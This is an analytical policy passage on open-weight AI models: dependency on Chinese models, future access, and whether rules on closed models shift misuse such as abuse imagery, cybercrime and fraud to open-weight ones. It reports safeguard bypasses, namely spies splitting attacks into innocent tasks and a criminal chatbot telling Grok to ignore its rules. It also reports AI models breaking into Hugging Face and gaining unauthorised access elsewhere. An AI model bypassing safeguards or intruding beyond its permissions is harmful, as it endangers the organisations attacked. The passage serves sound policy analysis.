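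Critics warn that free Chinese models could make the countries that adopt them dependent on China. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the models to Huawei's telecoms business, arguing that China gives away the weights and sells services that users come to depend on. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted the models uncritically. The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A country can't easily replace the equipment in its phone network, but it can run Qwen on an American cloud or fine-tune another model on the same data. The risk of dependency is greater if the country also buys Alibaba's cloud services and builds its systems around them.

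### If developers stop publishing

Access to future models is less secure. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models won't remain freely downloadable. CNAS (2026) introduces its October paper, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by describing China's draft export controls as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. The draft would still let open releases through automatically, so a complete stop looks unlikely for now. China seems more likely to hold back a few of its strongest models and keep publishing the rest.

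If Chinese developers published nothing stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro from January 2027, users of open-weight models would fall further behind the closed models, even if American developers kept up their pace. In early December, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the closed leaders than Kimi was, on one general index. At that pace, American developers would match Kimi after about three months, and users of open weights would from then on be about six months behind the closed models instead of three. If American developers stopped publishing too, the gap would grow by about a month every month, unless developers elsewhere released stronger models.

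Some governments are preparing for this by training their own models. CNAS finds that about 40 percent of national model projects now start from scratch, and that their number has roughly doubled every year. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, at most a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. That can be enough for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and it outperformed one of Meta's Llama models. Countries that want a model for advanced research or cyber defence will find it harder to do without foreign developers. CNAS recommends that Washington make these countries' access to American AI more predictable, which would also give them less reason to seek a Chinese replacement.

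## Effects on misuse and public safety

Criminals, like businesses, can often switch to an open-weight model when they lose access to a closed one. Some critics therefore argue that rules on closed providers move misuse to open-weight models without reducing it. The evidence for this is much stronger for some kinds of harm than for others.

### The displacement argument

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley quoted in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities once models with those capabilities are freely available. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, similarly expects cyberattackers to use downloadable models with fewer safeguards instead of the closed ones that American companies monitor.

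In full, the argument has four steps:

1. A rule makes a closed model harder to misuse, for example by requiring filters or identity checks.
2. An open-weight model can do the same job.
3. People who would have misused the closed model switch to the open-weight one.
4. The harm continues, but no provider sees the requests, so police and researchers know less about it.

The claim that rules on closed models push misuse to open-weight models needs separate evidence for each step. To show that a rule makes misuse harder, researchers would have to find that criminals succeed less often with the closed model after the rule takes effect. To show that an open-weight model can replace the closed one, they would have to test both on the same task, using equipment that a criminal could get. Evidence that criminals have switched can come from forum posts, malware and seized computers. Only a count of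 victims or attacks can show whether the harm has continued.

The argument also depends on how many people switch and how well they do afterwards. If a rule stops B harmful acts on closed models, the number it really prevents is

B × (1 − w × r),

where w is the share of those acts that people try again with an open-weight model, and r is how often they succeed compared with before. Suppose a rule stops 600 acts, people retry half of them, and the open-weight model works 60 percent as well. The rule then prevents 600 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 420 acts. It prevents none if everyone switches and succeeds as often as before. It could even increase harm if r were well above 1, which is possible because nobody can close the account of someone who runs a model at home.

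### Abuse imagery

Many committed producers of child sexual abuse imagery already avoid closed models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, calls open-source models offenders' "tool of choice" in *Harm without limits* (2026). Some dark-web forums warn members against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the provider's records might identify them, and ban members who try these services. For these offenders B is close to zero, so stricter rules on closed providers prevent very little.

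Known AI-generated abuse imagery is growing fast. The foundation's analysts identified 13 videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. They also identified about 4,600 images in 2025, for a total of 8,029 images and videos that year. In the first half of 2026 alone, they confirmed 6,310 images, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

None of these totals separates open-weight from closed models. Open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, which fits the rise in videos. But the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the count also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. The analysts can't see what offenders keep offline or exchange through encrypted networks. In December 2025, the analysts found 202 models that offenders were sharing on one dark-web forum to produce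 this material.

People can also use closed models for abuse on a large scale. In early 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in image generator, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) contrasts this with abuse that requires someone to adapt a model first. Grok's users needed no technical skill, and the pictures appeared directly on a large social network.

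xAI restricted the feature that January, after several governments had threatened action. Some users probably moved to other "nudify" apps, but it seems unlikely that most of them installed an image model at home. For people like these w is probably low, though nobody has published a count of how many switched.

### Cybercrime and fraud

Hughes and colleagues also studied ordinary cybercriminals, using more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The criminals mostly adopted mainstream AI products rather than tools built for crime. Beginners found little use for AI-written code because they could already get ready-made scripts. The researchers also think people exaggerate the role of jailbroken models in teaching hacking, since newcomers join these forums partly to socialize. They found encouraging signs that the safeguards on mainstream products limit new harms.

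This is good evidence that not every blocked criminal looks for an uncensored model. However, the researchers left out intelligence services and serious organised crime, and they published in March 2026, a month before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 greatly increased AI's hacking abilities.

Some capable attackers have also stayed with closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that spies it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The spies got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security company.

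Those attackers may simply have wanted the best model available. By June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 had got as far through a simulated company network in the British hacking tests as a Claude model released after the 2025 attacks. A group could therefore probably repeat those attacks now without Anthropic's knowledge.

Some criminals use whichever kind of model works, open-weight or closed. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two criminal chatbots, both sold under the name WormGPT. One ran on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral, and the other sent users' questions to xAI's hosted Grok with instructions to ignore Grok's rules.

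Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for language models on Hugging Face that lack safeguards. They mapped how 17,104 models descended from one another and from datasets with harmful content, then used a machine-learning system to label 11,598 of them as uncensored. They checked a random 84 of those, and all were uncensored. They also found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, offering services from erotic role-play to malicious code, and 32 related listings on three underground forums.

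The number of uncensored models reflects supply more than crime. The most downloaded was Mistral-7B, with over 19 million downloads. It is an ordinary base model that its developer published without safety training, and many businesses have built on it. The 52 applications and 32 listings are better evidence of misuse, but there are far fewer of them, and many of the applications offered sexual fiction, which is often legal when it involves adults.

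The data on fraud are weaker still. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-assisted scams as well documented but find little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Fraud statistics count victims and losses but rarely record which model wrote a message. Providers of closed models publish some examples. Anthropic found a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude for writing messages to romance scam targets. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them.

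### What the records miss

The table lists some recorded cases and how people found out about them.

| Case | Model | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Anthropic investigated its own users |
| Spying on about 30 organisations, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Anthropic investigated its own users |
| Sexualised pictures on X, 2026 | Grok (closed) | Users posted them publicly |
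| Malware that asked a model for commands, 2025 | Qwen (open-weight), through a hosted service | Ukraine's computer emergency team took the malware apart |
| 52 applications without safeguards, 2025 | Open-weight models | Researchers searched public directories of AI tools |
| Abuse imagery on dark-web forums | Mostly open-weight models | Analysts read the forums |
| Ransomware attack run by an AI agent, 2026 | Not stated | The security company Sysdig investigated the attack |

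Some closed providers publicly report the misuse they find in their own traffic, but they cannot see misuse of a model that runs on a private computer. Even when investigators uncover an attack, they may not identify the model used, as in several 2026 attacks that Aspen Digital describes.

The difference in detection rates makes closed models look worse than they are compared with open-weight ones. Suppose investigators discover 10 percent of the misuse of closed models and 0.5 percent of the misuse of open-weight models. If they record 100 cases on closed models and 20 on open-weight models, the actual totals are 1,000 and 4,000. The true detection rates are unknown, so nobody can tell from the published cases which kind of model criminals use more. The cases do show that some criminals keep using closed models even though the provider may catch them.

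### Marginal risk

A criminal's ability to use an open-weight model doesn't by itself show that publishing it made anyone less safe, because the criminal might have managed as well without it. Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what closed models, search engines and other tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

According to ComplexDiscovery, a Stanford policy brief from December 2023 made this comparison central to the debate about open models, and *Science* published a shorter version in 2024. The same year, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned it into a six-step method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An evaluator identifies the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against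 it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to measure the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse.

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the evidence for now instead of restricting open weights. The evidence is still thin. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with the alternatives, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed ones.

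Bengio and colleagues present marginal risk as one way to decide about open releases, but they share the worry that small increases add up. If ten releases each raise the total risk by 5 percent, together they raise it by 63 percent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). An evaluator can guard against this by also comparing the risk after each release with the risk on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025.

The marginal risk of an open-weight release, or the harm it adds, also depends on how strictly governments regulate closed models. Suppose criminals commit 100 harmful acts a year with a poorly protected closed model, and an open-weight release would let other people commit 5 more. The marginal risk is then 5 acts a year. If regulation leads the closed provider to add filters, they might stop 60 of the 100 acts. But if criminals use the open-weight model to carry out half of those 60 anyway, the marginal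 risk of the same release rises to 30 + 5 = 35. A developer therefore can't fairly defend a release by pointing to a closed model's weak safeguards if those safeguards are about to improve.

### Testing *The Open-Weight Paradox*

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by the Brazilian government adviser Vinicius Santana Gomes, extends the displacement argument to whole countries. It argues that most countries can't train advanced models, so if they lose legal access to open ones, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unofficial software. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI. The paper offers several indicators that this is already happening, but they are weaker evidence than the paper suggests.

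The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that buyers evade hardware controls, but not what happens when a government restricts a model or whether anyone used the chips to cause harm.

Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and programs such as Ollama made it easy to run them at home. No major government restricted the publication of open weights in that period, so restrictions can't explain the growth, which may have happened because people found the models useful.

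In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Of the indicators, this is the closest to displacement, because workers were getting round a ban. However, public AI tools include closed chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the survey concerns office workers breaking company policy, a very different group from criminals.

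A better test would compare misuse before and after a real restriction. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, researchers could have checked whether forum users discussed open-weight models more and whether attacks fell. The comparison would be imperfect because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, which might have attracted criminals even without the shutdown.

The paper is more convincing about why restricting open weights would leave some risks in place. It cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. It concedes that access limits, licences and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that these gains may disappear if people have no supervised alternative, such as affordable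 access to monitored cloud services.

The paper's main remedy is to build AI chips with controls that could record large training runs and restrict unapproved uses. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without such controls would stay in use for years. Even after those chips are retired, recording large training runs would do little about a small model that someone has already downloaded to a laptop.

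### What restrictions on closed models can still achieve

Displacement can happen only if an open-weight model can do the task, and the most dangerous abilities have usually appeared in closed models first. Until an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken some months, r is low for tasks that need those abilities.

Small obstacles, such as the removal of a harmful model from Hugging Face or the need to rent a large machine, can also stop casual wrongdoers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that the small models people can run at home are usually weaker than the best hosted ones.

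But these obstacles are shrinking. Users of ready-made uncensored models don't have to remove safeguards themselves, and the Internet Watch Foundation finds that people with no technical knowledge can now produce abuse imagery with a single application. A restriction that deters amateurs today may therefore deter fewer of them next year.

A delay can also give defenders time to repair their systems, but repairs can be slow. In Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders, the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 serious ones, and Anthropic had reported roughly 530 to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers had fixed 75, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

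Aspen Digital cites data showing that attackers begin to exploit a security flaw, on average, less than a day after it becomes public. Organisations take a median of 43 days, up from 32, to fully fix flaws that are on a US government list of those under attack. Restricting a model therefore protects people mainly if someone also pays for fixing the flaws.

### Open-weight models in defence

Restrictions can also hinder the defenders they are meant to help. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between several of the company's computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they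 couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The staff switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines. The model went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the sequence of the attack and identified the stolen credentials. This took hours instead of the usual days. No outside provider received the logs or the credentials in them.

The attacking models were closed and the defender used a Chinese open-weight model, which supporters of open weights have often mentioned since. But the break-in was an accident at a company that had reduced its models' refusals for a test, so it is weak evidence of which models criminals choose.

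Hugging Face advises preparing a capable model on one's own machines before an attack, but says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed providers could also solve part of the problem by placing fewer restrictions on verified defenders. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, says that some already do this for defensive work, but that academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get.

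Defenders have other uses for open-weight models. Cisco has released Antares, a family of small open-weight models that search software for vulnerabilities, and intends them for verified defenders. The security company Aisle claims that widely available and open-source models with good supporting tools can match or exceed Mythos's findings in some software. Aspen Digital warns that defenders also need people who can check the results, or the model will only give them a longer list of possible flaws.

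It is still unclear whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Defenders can inspect their own systems in full and often have more computing power, but an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. The same release may help a large software company with a security team and endanger a small hospital.

### Where rules on closed providers do most and least

Rules on closed providers are most effective against harm that the providers cause themselves. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Stricter testing rules would reduce this harm directly, because no criminal chose the model in any of these incidents and so nobody would have switched to another one.

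Rules that bind closed providers should do a lot to reduce impulsive misuse of popular apps such as Grok. A provider can change such an app for millions of people at once, and most of them probably won't bother to find and run another model.

The benefit is real but temporary for advanced hacking, and probably for biological weapons too. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. There is no public record of an attack of this kind, so w and r can't be estimated from past cases. Even a few months' delay could matter a great deal if it prevented one attack, but the delay would end when someone published an equally capable model without reliable safeguards.

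Rules on closed providers do less about fraud, because a model that fits on a laptop can write a convincing message. For a professional scammer, filters are mostly an inconvenience, although a provider's records can help the police trace one who keeps using a hosted service. The rules do least about abuse imagery that offenders make with models on their own computers, and many of those offenders already avoid hosted services.
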